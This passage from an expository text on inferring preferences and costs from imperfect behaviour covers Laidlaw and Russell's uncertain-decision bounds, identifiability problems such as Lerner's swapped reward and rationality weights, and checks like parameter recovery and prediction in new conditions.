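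An observer who ignores the mistakes sees the captain's caution as a preference for port B. Similarly, a tracker's caution about an unsteady hand can look like a dislike of effort.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that an agent's uncertainty can make its preferences easier to infer. They consider single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$.

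If the tests always gave a definite answer, every competent doctor would make the same decisions whatever their value of $c$, and no number of decisions would reveal it. With uncertain cases, the observer can look for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

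decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

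The doctor can be suboptimal. Suppose they look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best use of those two measurements. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the same formula applies, with $p_c$ calculated from the information the doctor uses. If the observer doesn't know, they can still recover $c$ under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed can grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

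However, if the observer assumes only that the doctor's average loss is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited data can't determine $c$. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Assuming that someone is nearly optimal isn't enough to identify their preferences, though a specific assumption about how they fall short of optimal can be.

Laidlaw and Russell hope that work like this will help AI systems understand people's preferences and fulfil them better, but warn that others could use the same understanding to manipulate people. They suggest that the results should also apply to sequences of decisions, which they did not analyse. Their observer, unlike the observer of a mouse tracker, sees the same information as the doctor and knows how likely each patient is to be ill.

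An agent's uncertainty can help the observer infer its costs, even when the observer has to infer the uncertainty too. Suppose someone reaches for a glass, and each centimetre of overshoot is three times as bad as a centimetre of undershoot because overshooting might knock the glass over. If they know exactly where the glass is and have a steady hand, they will aim straight at it, and the observer will learn nothing about how much worse overshooting is. If their belief about its position has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, they should aim 2 centimetres short. The observer can estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the reaches, then use the shortfall to infer the relative cost of overshooting. The ordinary tracker's cost treats both kinds of error alike, so its uncertainty about the dot reveals nothing extra about that cost.

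### Checks an observer can run

The most common check is *parameter recovery*, which researchers ran on simulated agents for most of the methods described so far. The simulations should have as many frames as the real recordings and cover the whole range of plausible parameters. If the estimates scatter widely, the observer can repeat the test with longer simulations. If the scatter shrinks, the problem was a shortage of data. If it doesn't, several parameter sets probably predict the same behaviour.

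A recovery test can miss equivalent parameters if it searches only some of the possible values. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) models a person who acts more rationally in some states than in others. The probability of a trajectory depends on the reward weights and the rationality weights only through their product, which stays the same if the two sets are swapped. Lerner recovered both sets in a small simulation with a limited list of candidate values, but notes that it is impossible to tell from one person's data which set is which. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill.

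The observer can also simulate agents that break the model's assumptions, such as trackers that plan only a short way ahead or people who misjudge their own eyesight. Fitting the usual model to their simulated behaviour shows which parameter estimates are wrong and by how much.

With real data, the observer can plot posterior samples of one parameter against another. A compact cloud means the data determine both parameters, if the model is right, while a ridge means they determine only a combination of the two. Two separate clusters suggest two distinct explanations, such as the same pair of gains in either order. A sampling algorithm can stay in one cluster and miss the other, so the observer should start it from several places, including the swapped values. If a parameter's posterior looks just like its prior, the recording contains almost no information about that parameter.

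Comparing models can reveal a false assumption, but only if the observer has thought of a better alternative. Straub and Rothkopf's comparison showed that people track more like agents with an effort cost than like agents without one. It couldn't have shown whether those people were short-sighted, because all the models that included effort assumed long-term planning. Even if Straub and Rothkopf had included a short-sighted model, it would have fitted the basic tracking task as well as the long-term planning model.

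Predicting behaviour in a new condition can separate models that fit the original recording equally well. Suppose the experimenter halves the mouse's sensitivity, so the hand must move twice as far for the same cursor movement. If effort depends on how far the hand moves, the effort cost of a given cursor movement quadruples. The short-sighted person with $c = 1$ should now close 20% of the gap in each frame, and the far-sighted person with $c = 2$ should close 30%. The observer should give the person time to get used to the new sensitivity before recording, and should fix the parameters using the original condition and make both predictions before looking at the new data.

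An inferred cost should also generalise to new situations better than copying the recorded behaviour does. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the inverted pendulum, using recordings that started at angles between −2 and 2 radians and an observer's model of the dynamics that was about 5% off. When they started the pendulum at 3 radians, a controller based on the inferred cost performed better than a neural network trained to copy the recorded actions. When an experimenter has told people what to aim for, Lerner suggests also computing the best policy for the inferred reward and checking how well it scores on the assigned task.
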